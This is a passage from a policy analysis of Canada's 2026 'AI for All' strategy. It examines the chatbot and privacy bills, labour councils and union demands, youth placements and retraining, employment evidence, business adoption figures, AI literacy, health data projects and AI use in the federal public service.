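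Another complaint is that the chatbot rules leave too much to future regulations. DLA Piper (2026) found the scope of the duties "largely unknown" as a result. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) reports that the government has left dozens of key issues to regulations. Geist also reports that one MP defended this by claiming a complete bill would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible. Some flexibility makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly, but Parliament will have to vote without knowing which chatbots the law will cover.

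### What the bills leave out

The two bills deal with some of the same problems as the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which lapsed in January 2025, but neither replaces it.

| Subject | AIDA, with the 2023 amendments | Bills C-34 and C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots | General duties for systems that can serve many tasks | Detailed safety duties |
| Automated decisions about people | Risk assessment and reduction for high-impact systems | Disclosure, and a way to challenge significant decisions |
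| Powerful models that businesses build into their own products | Duties divided among the companies that build and supply them | No general safety duties |
| Releasing a system likely to cause serious harm | A specific offence | No equivalent offence |
| Enforcement | The industry minister, with an AI and Data Commissioner | A separate commission |

The largest gap concerns developers of the most capable models. Bill C-34 covers them only if they also operate a large public chatbot, and then mainly for what the chatbot does in conversation. Neither bill would make them test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft or report serious accidents. If a company developed a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems and sold it only to other businesses, it would have no chatbot duties. Canada would instead depend on CAISI's research and the voluntary cooperation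 promised in the strategy.

C-36 leaves a smaller gap in automated decisions. Under C-36, a rejected job applicant might learn that software had made the decision and be able to challenge it, whereas AIDA would have required a risk assessment beforehand. An earlier assessment matters for bias because an individual applicant can rarely see that a system is rejecting a whole group of people.

### A general AI law or several specific ones

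Solomon chose specific laws, which fit his view that Canada would gain little by restricting AI on its own. Dan Debow of Build Canada had also opposed bringing back AIDA.

One argument for this approach is that it avoids the trouble with AIDA's undefined "high-impact" systems. C-34 names behaviour that a company can test for, such as a chatbot claiming to be a doctor. Specific laws can also build on existing knowledge of privacy or child safety, and Parliament can pass one even if another stalls, whereas the privacy reform and AIDA lapsed together in C-27.

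Mary Wells proposed red lines and independent monitoring while on the Task Force, but these do not fit easily into a privacy or social media law. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has criticized Bill C-36 for not doing enough about documented harms from AI. Scassa argues that certification and audits need a law behind them, and this argument also applies to voluntary cooperation with frontier AI companies.

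The choice between a specific law and a general one depends largely on where the harm arises. If a chatbot manipulates a teenager or a shop misuses a customer's data, a specific law can set a clear duty for the company that deals with that person. A specific law works less well when a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, since the victim may never have used the product and the developer may have no customers in Canada. Someone has to test for that ability before release, and a general law could require any developer that does business in Canada to do so. Canada would still have trouble enforcing such a rule against foreign companies, which is the strongest part of Solomon's argument against acting alone.

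Parliament could combine the two approaches by passing a short law for developers of the most capable models alongside C-34 and C-36. The law would apply to only a few companies, so it would avoid much of the uncertainty over "high-impact" systems. AI for All contains no plan for such a law.

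## Jobs, training and the AI and Labour Advisory Council

Bills C-34 and C-36 would protect people mainly as users of online services and as customers. For people worried about their jobs, the government offered training, work placements and a new advisory council.

### How the unions got a council

Solomon held his first meetings with labour leaders about the strategy in the last week of April 2026, the week of the spring economic update. By early May he had met more than a dozen unions, including Unifor, Teamsters Canada, CUPE and the Canadian Labour Congress (CLC), a national federation of unions, according to BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*. The unions raised skills training, how employers would use AI on job sites, whether workers could see how automated systems reach decisions, and whether a human would stay involved.

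He told BetaKit about the council on 5 May and announced it at a Toronto conference two days later. He said the purpose of meeting the unions was to show them that "we are developing our strategy with labour in mind". His office called the council a "standing consultation mechanism between labour and the AI ministry" and said it would give workers a direct voice in how Canada governs and uses AI, advise on the labour market, and help shape rules that affect workers.

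Unions had wanted a council like this for a while. In earlier parliamentary testimony, republished on openparliament.ca, a union witness asked for a representative advisory council on AI and for workers to have the right to be informed and consulted when employers bring in AI systems.

Solomon's office had promised to give more details about the council when the strategy came out, but the government did not mention the council in the June document. On 7 October, CUPE (2026) described the council's first meeting and labelled its photograph of the event September 2026. The members are Solomon, secretary of state for labour John Zerucelli, former CLC president Senator Hassan Yussuff, and representatives of CUPE and 11 other unions, which CUPE did not name. The council appears to have met only once by early December.

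The AI and Labour Advisory Council is easy to confuse with the Tripartite Advisory Council, which the government launched two months before Solomon announced the AI council. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Government of Canada creates new Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* (2026) describes the older council.

| | Tripartite Advisory Council | AI and Labour Advisory Council |
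|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 12 March 2026 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Subject | Labour policy in general | AI's effects on workers and the policies to govern it |
| Ministers involved | Patty Hajdu (jobs) and John Zerucelli (labour) | Evan Solomon (AI) and John Zerucelli |
| Unions | The CLC, Unifor and the Quebec federation FTQ | 12 unions |
| Employers | Three employer associations | None, by CUPE's account |
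| Planned meetings | Every three months, or when the ministers decide | No published schedule |

The difference in membership matters because employers decide how to use AI at work. A union on the Tripartite Advisory Council could propose a notice period for new AI systems and hear employers' objections directly, whereas a union on the AI council can persuade only the government. Solomon has no authority over labour law, so Zerucelli's presence is important if the council is to affect more than the strategy's wording.

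Neither body can make rules. The AI and Labour Advisory Council is also separate from the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence. The latter's 13 members include the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Sanja Fidler and the investor Patrick Pichette, but no union leader (Nichols, 2026, *Federal government launches new national AI council*). Unions can therefore advise the AI minister, while business and research representatives can advise the prime minister.

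The government has set up a similar council for the arts. Canadian Heritage announced the council's members on 19 November in *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026).

### What would make AI "pro-worker"

At the launch, Carney called Canada's approach "prudent, pragmatic, and pro-worker", according to Unpublished.ca (2026). In May, Hemmadi had reported a pledge that the strategy would include training and adoption measures to keep people in jobs. Under the June text, which is looser, pro-worker technology should assist workers without replacing them and help people move into "higher-value roles".

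The government gave no test for deciding whether a particular use of AI is pro-worker, but its other promises suggest one. It wants productivity gains to reach "paychecks, not just profits", and workers to help shape how their workplaces adopt AI. By that test, an AI system would be pro-worker if the people affected kept their jobs or moved to work at least as good, shared in the gains and had a say before the system was adopted. They could also reasonably expect to be able to challenge decisions the system made about them.

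Suppose a company with 40 customer service agents buys software that drafts replies and lets each agent handle twice as many questions. The company could keep all 40 and answer customers faster, or dismiss 20. Either way, it would count toward the government's adoption target. The strategy sets no staffing conditions on the loans and grants that might help pay for the software, and it does not require the company to tell the agents in advance.

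Existing contracts may require employers to consult workers about AI. The law firm Torys (2026) advises employers to record how they use AI in employment decisions, who is accountable and when a person must review the result. It also recommends involving employees in planned AI projects, including through any notice, consultation or bargaining that collective agreements or workplace policies require. Unionized workers might therefore have a right to be consulted, while workers without a union or a workplace policy would be consulted only if their employer chose to do so.

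A contributor to Policy Options (2026) proposed a registry that would make the idea easier to enforce. Employers would publicly list the AI systems they use to manage people, for workers, unions and job applicants to consult, and would give regulators more detail in confidence. Ottawa could start with companies that hold federal contracts, and the provinces could copy the model in their own laws. The registry would not stop companies from dismissing workers, but it would let workers question systems they might otherwise not know about.

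The examples in the strategy reveal little about how AI affects workers. ISED presents Maya HTT, a Quebec engineering company, as proof that the approach works. More than 200 of its AI projects have raised production-line output by an average of 17 percent, with over 1,000 jobs "created and maintained". The output figure does not measure whether workers benefited. The government also combines jobs created with jobs maintained, so readers cannot tell how many were new, and it gives no figure for jobs lost.

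### The OECD survey

The government's broadest evidence that AI can be good for workers is an OECD survey. ISED reports that 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved their performance, and that AI users were "four times more likely" to report gains in job satisfaction, health and fair management.

In early 2022, the OECD surveyed about 5,300 workers and 2,000 companies in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so the answers mostly concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that inspect products or detect fraud. The 80 percent figure refers only to workers who used AI.

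The "four times" figure is easy to misread because ISED left out the comparison. The OECD found that AI users were over four times as likely to report an improvement in their satisfaction or health as a deterioration, not that they were four times as likely as other workers to be satisfied or healthy. That is still a good result, but it reflects how users judged their own experience and doesn't compare them with similar people who don't use AI.

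The survey also leaves out the people who most concern the unions. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI would not have been surveyed as users, and the survey did not cover hospitals, schools, shops, the arts or the public service. The OECD also found that workers did better when their employers trained and consulted them, which supports the unions' request for a right to consultation at least as much as it supports the government's case for adoption.

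### The 90,000 jobs and placements

The government divided the 90,000 jobs and placements it promised young people among several programmes.

| Programmes | Number | What they normally offer |
|---|---|---|
| Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs | 45,000 | Wage subsidies for employers that take on students and young people for a limited time |
| Others, "such as the Skills for Success Program" | 35,000 | In the case of Skills for Success, training in basic skills such as reading, numeracy and computer use |
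| ADOPT and AI+X, run by Mitacs | 10,000 | Mitacs is a non-profit known for arranging student internships with companies |

Most of the first 45,000 positions would probably have existed anyway. In Budget 2025, seven months before the launch, the government had already funded about 100,000 Canada Summer Jobs positions for 2026 and about 55,000 student work placements for the following school year. Spread evenly over five years, 45,000 is 9,000 a year, less than 6 percent of those 155,000 positions. The government could meet this part of the target without creating any extra positions, by steering existing subsidies toward work that involves AI or by counting placements that already involve it.

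The 35,000 are harder to assess. The government named only one of the programmes and called the places "job opportunities", although Skills for Success mainly pays for training, which may make young people more employable but does not give them a job. The 10,000 Mitacs places look most closely tied to AI, since the strategy names both schemes for that purpose, but the government did not say how many were already planned.

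None of the ten measures that make up the strategy's $2.36 billion in new and expanded funding is for these placements. Unless the government finds more money elsewhere, existing budgets will have to cover most of them. The 90,000 placements are more accurately described as a plan to give AI a larger place in youth programmes than as additional openings.

That could still help. A student who spends four months setting up an AI system at a small company gains experience that is hard to get in a classroom, and the company gets help it might not otherwise afford. But "AI-related" has no definition here either, so a summer job spent using a chatbot to write newsletters could count the same as one spent building software.

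### Retraining for people already at work

For mid-career workers, the government promised to "assess" existing training, including in the skilled trades, and then expand employer-led training across the country, giving strong priority to AI skills. It plans to involve colleges, polytechnics and CÉGEPs (Quebec's public colleges). It gave no budget, number of places or date.

Employer-led training suits people whose jobs will change. A machinist, for example, can best learn a new inspection system from the company that uses it. It works less well for people whose jobs will disappear, because employers have little reason to pay for skills that staff will take elsewhere, and someone who has been laid off has no employer to lead the training. The strategy mainly offers these people the federal Job Bank, with AI job matching and links to free or low-cost short courses.

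In September 2025 the government put $9 million into AI Pathways, a project in which Amii, the Edmonton institute, is to train nearly 5,000 energy workers. That is about $1,800 per worker, enough for a short course but not to retrain someone for a new occupation. At that rate, training one million workers would cost $1.8 billion.

The government also wants to use its existing Women's Program to speed up AI adoption in mostly female occupations that face early disruption, while "softening transition shocks". It did not explain how faster adoption would soften the shock in jobs that AI threatens. Training workers before the software is introduced might help.

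The plan also includes workforce alliances, groups of governments, employers, unions, educators and Indigenous partners that would identify skill shortages in a particular industry and coordinate training and investment. The government promised alliances in six sectors, one more than the five priority sectors elsewhere in the strategy, but did not list the six. At least one has started. Hajdu attended the launch of the Energy and Electricity Workforce Alliance at Hydro Ottawa on 2 September, according to a photo caption in BNN Bloomberg's *Liberals will not compromise right to strike or bargain, jobs minister vows* (2026). The alliance's name suggests a focus on the shortage of workers in a growing industry, which is useful but a different problem from helping people in shrinking occupations.

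Statistics Canada is to track AI's effects through its Artificial Intelligence and Technology Measurement Program. Ottawa had already set aside $25 million over six years for the programme, according to AllMind AI's *Unions press Ottawa to force companies to consult employees before adopting AI*. Unions also want better tracking of layoffs that result from AI. Ordinary employment statistics count job losses but do not record whether software replaced the workers.

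Official data can also be slow to appear. In June 2026, Statistics Canada published *Workplace artificial intelligence use*, a profile of workers aged 15 to 69 based on its survey of working conditions. It found that generative AI was the most common kind of AI at work, but the data covered September 2024 to July 2025, so even the newest were almost a year old.

### What the employment figures show

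There is little sign of mass job losses from AI so far. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) sorted jobs by how much of the work AI could affect and how likely it was to assist the worker rather than take over. They compared employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. Employment generally grew whatever the level of exposure, whereas large-scale replacement should have shrunk the jobs most exposed to AI and least likely to benefit from it.

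The study describes trends and cannot isolate the effect of AI. Mehdi and Frenette noted that some of the trends began before AI tools were widely available. The more recent ones could also reflect the end of the pandemic, rapid population changes, trade tensions with the United States or a mix of these.

Total employment can also hide a change in hiring. A company that uses AI to do more with fewer people can stop replacing workers who leave, without dismissing anyone. Researchers at the Bank of Canada looked for this by separating how often people lose or leave their jobs from how quickly unemployed people find new ones, since both affect the risk of unemployment. They compared occupations using an index of exposure to AI.

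They found almost no difference in how often people lost or left jobs, but people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work. The estimated gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 2.2 percentage points in 2015 to 2019 and 13.9 points in 2025, according to The Logic. For example, if 50 of every 100 job seekers in the least exposed occupations found work, about 48 in the most exposed occupations would have done so before the pandemic and 36 in 2025.

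The Bank's researchers called these early signals and did not conclude that AI alone was responsible. Their comparison spans the pandemic, and many exposed occupations are office and technology jobs, where hiring boomed and then slowed for reasons other than AI. Still, the result is stronger evidence of a problem than the overall employment figures, because it covers the part of the labour market where an early effect would most likely appear.

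Young people have the most to lose if companies hire less, because they are looking for their first jobs. According to The Logic, they are also more concentrated in occupations with moderate or high exposure to AI. The evidence on how they have fared is mixed. Signal49 reported that Statistics Canada data showed an increase in employment among Canadians aged 15 to 29, but its own research found that employers were more likely to cut junior roles because of AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that the share of people in their twenties working in well-paid, highly exposed occupations had slipped since 2022, but it too had difficulty identifying AI's role.

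In employer surveys, 6 percent of Canadian companies that had introduced AI reported reducing employment as a result in 2024, and by mid-2025, 12 percent of adopters expected job losses, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is Canadian labour ready for the AI invasion*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers actual cuts and the second expected ones. Since fewer than 15 percent of businesses use AI, the adopters expecting job losses make up less than 2 percent of all businesses.

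That share would grow if the government met its goal of having 60 percent of businesses use AI. If 12 percent of those businesses still expected to cut jobs, they would be about 7 percent of all businesses. The overall effect on jobs would depend on how large those companies were and on how many people other companies hired.

All of these figures also stop at or before the end of 2025. They describe how companies used earlier systems, and AI has become much more capable since.

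### The unions' objections and the ministers' reply

Unions reacted differently to the strategy. In the Canadian Labour Congress' *Statement from CLC President, Bea Bruske, on the Federal Government's AI strategy* (2026), Bruske welcomed the government's "proactive approach" but called for stronger AI laws, independent oversight and a greater role for unions. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, which represents federal professionals, was more critical, objecting in *"AI for all" holds little for public sector workers* (2026) that the plan had few concrete protections for the public servants who would have to use or oversee AI.

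The National Union of Public and General Employees (NUPGE) made the most detailed criticism in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026). NUPGE agreed with the government that workers should help shape how employers use AI, but argued that they can do so most effectively through collective bargaining. It found nothing in the strategy to make it easier to join a union or negotiate over new technology, and nothing in employment standards to stop employers from using AI to spy on staff. Its president, Bert Blundon, compared the plan to playing hockey short-handed, always defending and never moving forward.

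On 30 April, an alliance of unions representing 32,000 telecommunications workers told a House of Commons committee that companies were using AI to monitor staff and to disguise the accents of overseas call centre workers, according to Narcity's *Telecom union wants restrictions over use of AI*. Disguising accents would make it easier for companies to move Canadian employees' work abroad without automating it. The government's definition of pro-worker technology does not clearly cover this kind of job loss.

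CUPE presented a list of demands at the new council's first meeting. The table compares them with the strategy and Bill C-36, the privacy bill.

| CUPE's demand | What the government has offered |
|---|---|
| Notice to unions, and consultation, before an employer introduces AI | A general aim that workers should help shape adoption, with no duty on employers |
| Negotiation over the effects on jobs and working conditions | No change to bargaining law in the strategy |
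| A ban on automated decisions about discipline, dismissal and other important matters | Disclosure of such decisions and a way to challenge them, under C-36 |
| A ban on constant surveillance and on facial or emotion recognition at work | General privacy rules under C-36 |
| Better Employment Insurance for people who lose their jobs | Nothing in the strategy |

PIPSC wanted protections in public servants' collective agreements and a permanent joint committee to oversee the government's own use of AI. The committee would have more influence than the council Solomon created because it would monitor AI systems as well as give advice.

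Ministers have responded mainly by promising workers training and a voice. "Workers are at the heart of this, jobs are at the heart of this," Solomon told BetaKit in May. At the launch, Carney promised to give workers, businesses and students "the tools to expand their knowledge", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Carney launches ‘AI for all’ strategy*. Neither statement offers workers any protection if an employer decides to replace them. Solomon's council may still propose protections, and he and Zerucelli have at least heard the demands in person.

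The government could also point to the limits of its authority. The Canada Labour Code, the federal law on employment and bargaining, covered about 22,000 private employers and their 1.06 million employees in late 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Building Canada Strong for All*. That is roughly 5 percent of employed people in Canada. A federal duty to give notice would therefore leave most workers unprotected unless the provinces imposed one too. But the Code covers banks and telecommunications companies, which are among the most likely to use AI on a large scale, and Ottawa is a very large employer, so it could act in these areas without waiting for the provinces.

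Relations with the unions worsened in the autumn for reasons largely unrelated to AI. In September, Hajdu said the government would not interfere with the right to strike. By October, unions were fighting strike restrictions in another government bill, C-39. The Canadian Labour Congress' *Canada’s labour leaders to establish war room to fight Carney’s strike restrictions* (2026) warned of years of labour conflict and costly constitutional challenges. The dispute matters for AI because unions would have less leverage in negotiations over new technology if they could not credibly threaten to strike.

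The unions' demands would mostly help people who already have jobs. Notice and bargaining give employees a chance to prevent a dismissal, and Employment Insurance supports those who have worked enough hours to qualify. But if the Bank of Canada's early findings are right, the first people to suffer may be those whom companies never hire. Work placements would address that problem better than new bargaining rights, provided employers would not have offered them anyway and they lead to permanent jobs. The government has not yet shown that its 90,000 placements would meet either condition.

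## Getting people, businesses and public services to use AI

Training and work placements can prepare people for workplaces that use AI, but most Canadian businesses do not use it yet. The government calls this the adoption gap. When BetaKit asked Solomon in July why Ottawa should promote one particular technology, he compared AI to broadband, public broadcasting and school supplies, which governments help to spread so that everyone can benefit (*Q&A*, 2026). The comparison suits free courses for the public better than help for businesses, because a company that expects to profit from AI already has a reason to buy it. The case for helping businesses therefore depends on what is stopping them from using AI.

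### How many Canadians and businesses use AI

The strategy cites several measures of AI use, which range from 8 percent to almost half because they count different things.

| Who | Share | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, year to spring 2025 | 12.2% | Using AI to produce goods or deliver services |
| Businesses, year to spring 2026 | 19.2% | The same |
| SMEs | About 8% | Having "adopted" AI, which the strategy does not define |
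| SME owners | Nearly half | Having experimented with generative AI |
| Individuals | 37% | Using AI, for any purpose |

Suppose the owner of a small roofing company once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement. She would count as an SME owner who has experimented with AI, and perhaps as one of the 37 percent of individuals. Her company would probably not count as a business that uses AI to deliver its services, but it would if she started using software to measure roofs from aerial photographs.

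The second figure in the table came out on 11 June, a week after the strategy's launch. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 19.2 percent, about three times the 6.1 percent of two years earlier. ISED had expected 14.5 percent, based on companies' own plans.

This makes the target of 60 percent by 2034 look easier. Adoption now has to grow about threefold in eight years, or by 15 percent a year, instead of fivefold in nine. But the survey closed on 6 May, before the government launched the strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the increase. Some of the later growth would presumably have happened without it too.

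The new figures also give only partial support to the claim that small companies are far behind. Among businesses with one to four employees, 19.9 percent used AI, slightly more than the average, compared with 27.8 percent of those with 100 or more. The share among businesses in between must therefore be below the average. Statistics Canada surveys only businesses with employees. Of the 21,105 in its sample, 9,251 responded, so small differences between groups may not mean much.

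Differences between industries are much larger. About 42 percent of businesses in information and culture used AI, and 40 percent in finance and insurance, compared with 9.2 percent in construction and 4.5 percent in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. Agriculture is one of the strategy's five priority sectors. ISED reports that over 80 percent of the largest farms used or planned to adopt at least one digital tool by 2025, but this figure includes farms that only had plans and tools that may not involve AI.

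### Why businesses say they do not need it

The government's diagnosis of a "translation problem" rests mainly on the finding that 78 percent of companies that have not adopted AI do not see how it would benefit their goods or services. The figure probably comes from the survey for the third quarter of 2025, which Bryan, Sood and Johnston examined for Statistics Canada in *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada*.

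The answer alone does not prove this diagnosis. A company may not know what AI can do for it, in which case better explanations would help. It may know but find no suitable product for sale, in which case new products would help. It may also be right that AI has little to offer, and then neither would help.

In the spring 2026 survey, 40 percent of all businesses said AI was not relevant to them. Assuming no current user gave this answer, that is about half of the businesses that do not use AI. Many non-users, then, did not dismiss AI as irrelevant, though this result is not directly comparable with the 78 percent because the questions differ.

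The differences by company size give the government some support. About 41 percent of businesses with fewer than 20 employees called AI irrelevant, compared with 21 percent of those with 100 or more. Larger companies have more office work to automate, but they also have staff with time to look into new software. If lack of time explains part of the difference, advice could help smaller companies.

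Few businesses named practical barriers. Some 13.4 percent said concerns about cybersecurity or privacy limited their use of AI, and 10.6 percent said cost did. Businesses in information and culture, which use AI the most, were also the most likely to report both. Companies seem to discover these problems once they seriously consider using AI. Better privacy rules may therefore do more to expand AI use at companies that already have it than to persuade a builder who sees no use for it.

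### One company and the help on offer

The owner of a steel door manufacturer in Saskatchewan with 30 employees might wonder whether cameras could spot defects and software could draft price quotes.

The door maker could start with the AI Literacy and Adoption Assessment, an online tool meant to help smaller companies judge whether they are ready for AI, find uses for it, estimate the effects and identify suitable programmes. In June the government promised only to "support the development" of this tool. Its value to her would depend on how specific it was, since a list of general uses would not tell her whether a camera can detect a bad weld on her production line.

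If the cameras looked promising, she could apply to the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, which is to receive another $500 million. Federal regional development agencies run it and usually cover part of a project's cost, often through interest-free loans. The initiative also supports companies that develop and sell AI, so not all of the money will go to businesses like hers.

She could borrow the rest through LIFT, a $500 million programme run by the federal lender BDC. A loan makes sense for cameras, computers and installation, which cost a lot at the start and pay off later. It makes less sense for the software that drafts quotes, which she could probably get for a modest monthly fee.

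The tax measures also favour the cameras. The Productivity Super-Deduction, announced in Budget 2025, lets businesses deduct more of the cost of certain investments right away. This improves cash flow, but a company that makes no profit gains little at first. The research tax credit (SR&ED) would help only if adapting the cameras involved technical uncertainty, because buying a finished product does not qualify. The November budget added more incentives for business investment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal budget unveils new tax measures aimed at growing businesses in Canada* (2026).

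The owner would therefore have to deal with a regional agency, a bank and the tax authority, each with its own rules. A company with 300 employees can give this work to someone in its finance department, but the owner of a company with 30 may have to do it in the evening.

The programmes are also small compared with the target. Canada has more than a million businesses with employees, so raising the share that use AI from 19 to 60 percent means over 400,000 new users. The $1 billion for the regional initiative and LIFT comes to less than $2,500 for each of them. BDC can lend some of the money again as borrowers repay their loans, but most businesses will have to adopt AI without either programme. The programmes could do more by paying for a few projects in each industry and publishing the costs and results, including the failures, because a door maker would learn more from another door maker's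 experience than from a general guide.

### AI courses for the public

The government has moved faster on AI literacy, the ability to understand what AI does, use it and recognize its mistakes. Solomon launched the National AI Literacy Initiative in Edmonton on 9 September. Amii, the city's AI institute, is to provide free courses for students, educators, workers and communities, according to ISED's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026). Amii was already training 125,000 students a year.

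The government gave the initiative $13 million (Friesen, 2026, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*). The courses are intended for up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 school educators. In June the government had promised to train a little over 3,000 educators, so its target for educators grew about sixteenfold in three months. If the initiative reached everyone in both groups, it would have about $12 per person, which is enough for an online course but not for much in-person teaching.

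The training for the general public will take 90 minutes and was due to go live in December (Nichols, 2026, *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month*). A short course is easier to finish, and 90 minutes is enough to explain why a chatbot can invent a source or why people should not give it their medical records, but not to teach an accountant how to check AI-generated work.

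The 90-minute course could raise the share of Canadians who say they have had AI training above the current 24 percent, but the government would learn more by testing whether participants recognize errors and fraud better afterwards. The strategy also gives public libraries and community organizations a role, especially in rural, remote and northern regions. They could reach people who would never look for an online course, though their staff would need time and training.

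### An AI agent for every student

The government made a more ambitious promise to post-secondary students, saying that all of them, in fields from the arts to medicine, would get "trusted AI agents" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). It wants students to gain experience with these tools before they start work. Students who cannot afford a subscription would benefit most, since many of their classmates already pay for one.

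The strategy does not name a supplier, a price or a starting date, and there was no sign of a contract by early December. Canada has more than two million post-secondary students, so the agents would cost at least $120 million a year at $5 a month per student, or $480 million at $20. The lower figure is almost as much as the strategy's new money for creators, CanCode and AI safety combined. A bulk contract could lower the price, and the government could also decide that a basic chatbot is enough.

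Data protection is a harder problem, because students may ask an agent about their health or immigration status as well as their essays. The government has not explained what makes an agent "trusted". A contract would have to specify who can read the conversations, how long the supplier keeps them and whether it may use them to train its models. If the supplier were American, US authorities might be able to demand the data under the CLOUD Act.

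Universities are already making their own arrangements. The University of Toronto's *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage for responsible AI* describes a multi-year partnership with the company. It is not clear whether a federal agent would replace such agreements, help pay for them or give students a second tool. Ottawa could avoid some duplication by letting institutions choose from several approved suppliers, which would also respect provincial authority over education.

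### The health mission and its data

The AI Missions Program is meant for projects where hospitals, researchers and companies may each have part of what is needed, but nobody is responsible for bringing the parts together. A mission would set a measurable public goal and direct money and partners toward it. The first mission has $200 million for health care. It may aim to improve access to family doctors, shorten emergency room waits, and reduce avoidable visits and physicians' paperwork.

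The strategy promises "clear, measurable targets" for its missions but sets none for this one. The mission's funding is also tiny compared with Canada's health spending of nearly $400 billion a year. It can pay for trials and for the first hospitals to use a successful system, but the provinces would have to fund most of any expansion.

The mission could build on Amii's Jenkins project, an open-source scribe that drafts doctors' notes. Hundreds of emergency physicians in Alberta use it and, according to ISED, see "up to 20 percent more patients per shift". That figure is a maximum, so the typical gain could be much smaller. The mission could test the scribe's effects by giving it to some emergency departments before others and comparing waiting times and errors in the notes.

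Many medical AI systems also need data from more than one hospital. A model trained in Toronto may work badly in Halifax if the patients are different or the hospitals record blood tests differently. The government is putting $200 million, separate from the mission's funding, into two data projects.

- **The Health Sector Data Space** ($100 million) will link standardized datasets for clinical trials, research on health services and the measurement of their performance. The government's partner is the Canadian Institute for Health Information, which compiles national health statistics.
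- **VITAL** ($100 million) is an existing platform that connects hospital records, such as scans, prescriptions and vital signs, across several provinces. It will expand to five more.

ISED reports that AI applications are already in use in several provinces, including some that predict heart disease or detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than 80 Canadian companies work with health data and AI, and the government wants VITAL to give them a national base.

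The two projects could speed up research considerably, but they depend on public consent as well as technology. Removing names does not always make a medical record anonymous, because a rare disease and a postal code can be enough to identify someone. The strategy promises security and privacy but does not say whether patients could refuse to take part or what companies would pay for access. Both questions matter because the government considers trust a condition for using AI.

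### The CHARTWatch study

The government cites CHARTWatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, as an example of AI in health care. It analyses patients' blood pressure, heart rate and other data, and alerts doctors and nurses when someone is likely to deteriorate. ISED reports that unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after the hospital started using it.

The figure comes from Verma and colleagues (2024), *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration*, published in the Canadian Medical Association Journal. They compared 4,023 admissions to the general internal medicine ward between November 2020 and June 2022, when CHARTWatch was running, with 9,626 admissions from the years before, adjusting for differences between the two groups. Their main measure was deaths among patients not receiving palliative care.

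These deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.6 percent of admissions, or by about five per 1,000. After adjustment, the relative reduction was 26 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 45 percent, so the result was only just statistically significant.

The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, affected most of the period the system was running. To check for this, they also looked at wards that did not use CHARTWatch, where deaths fell slightly too, from 2.1 to 1.9 percent. The study was too small to establish that the ward with CHARTWatch had really improved more.

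The hospital also introduced procedures for responding to the alerts, so the result reflects the software and the staff's response together. A hospital that bought the program but had no nurses free to respond might see no benefit. One encouraging study supports CHARTWatch, but the government went too far in presenting the system as proof of what AI can do "at scale". A trial that introduced it in several hospitals in random order would be a good use of the mission's money.

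### AI in the federal public service

The federal government also wants to use more AI itself. In Budget 2025, it planned an Office of Digital Transformation (Global Government Forum, *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government*, 2025). The June strategy gave this office the job of speeding up the purchase and delivery of AI.

On 3 September Carney launched a larger organization, Digital Transformation Canada (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada*, 2026). It combines Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's computing, with the Canadian Digital Service and parts of other departments. The new organization is meant to build systems that several departments can share, give public servants better tools and use federal purchasing to help Canadian technology companies grow.

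*Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026) argued that putting policy and money in one place gives the government a better chance of coordinating its digital work. It identifies Patrick Pichette as chief executive. He is the Task Force member whose investment firm has a stake in Cohere, so the government needs clear public rules on which purchasing decisions he may take part in.

Public servants already have an AI chatbot called CANChat. According to The Logic, they can choose between several models, including Cohere's Command A, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a version of Meta's Llama. Shared Services recommends different models for different tasks and pays Cohere a flat fee for a copy of its model that runs on approved computers in Canada. In August 2025 the government also signed an agreement with Cohere to explore further uses of AI in public services (Government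 of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). Global News reported that the agreement involved no money and had no formal deadlines.

Budget 2026 set up a Government Transformation Fund of $1 billion over five years for information technology projects that improve services or make the public service more productive, Pringle reported. The government also plans a Digital Transformation Canada Act.

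The strategy's Innovation Fellows Program, meant to bring technical experts into government for short periods, has become a fellowship at the new organization. Pringle put its budget at $17.6 million over five years, while Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, gave $21.8 million. With the lower figure, and assuming each fellow costs $200,000 a year, the government could employ about 18 at a time, which is enough to help choose and test important systems but not to build them.

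Osborne, a researcher at the Canadian Shield Institute, pointed out that the government had given no details of the projects the $1 billion would support. She thought the fund could help departments develop their own systems with Canadian suppliers, but could also pay for more rented foreign services.

The government has promised to keep a "human in the loop" for meaningful decisions and to make its AI systems work equally well in English and French. The first promise could be hard to keep while the public service shrinks by 10 percent. An official who has 20 seconds instead of five minutes to review an AI recommendation on a benefit claim will probably just approve it. The government could check this by publishing how often officials overrule the AI and how often people win appeals.

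### Whether adoption raises productivity

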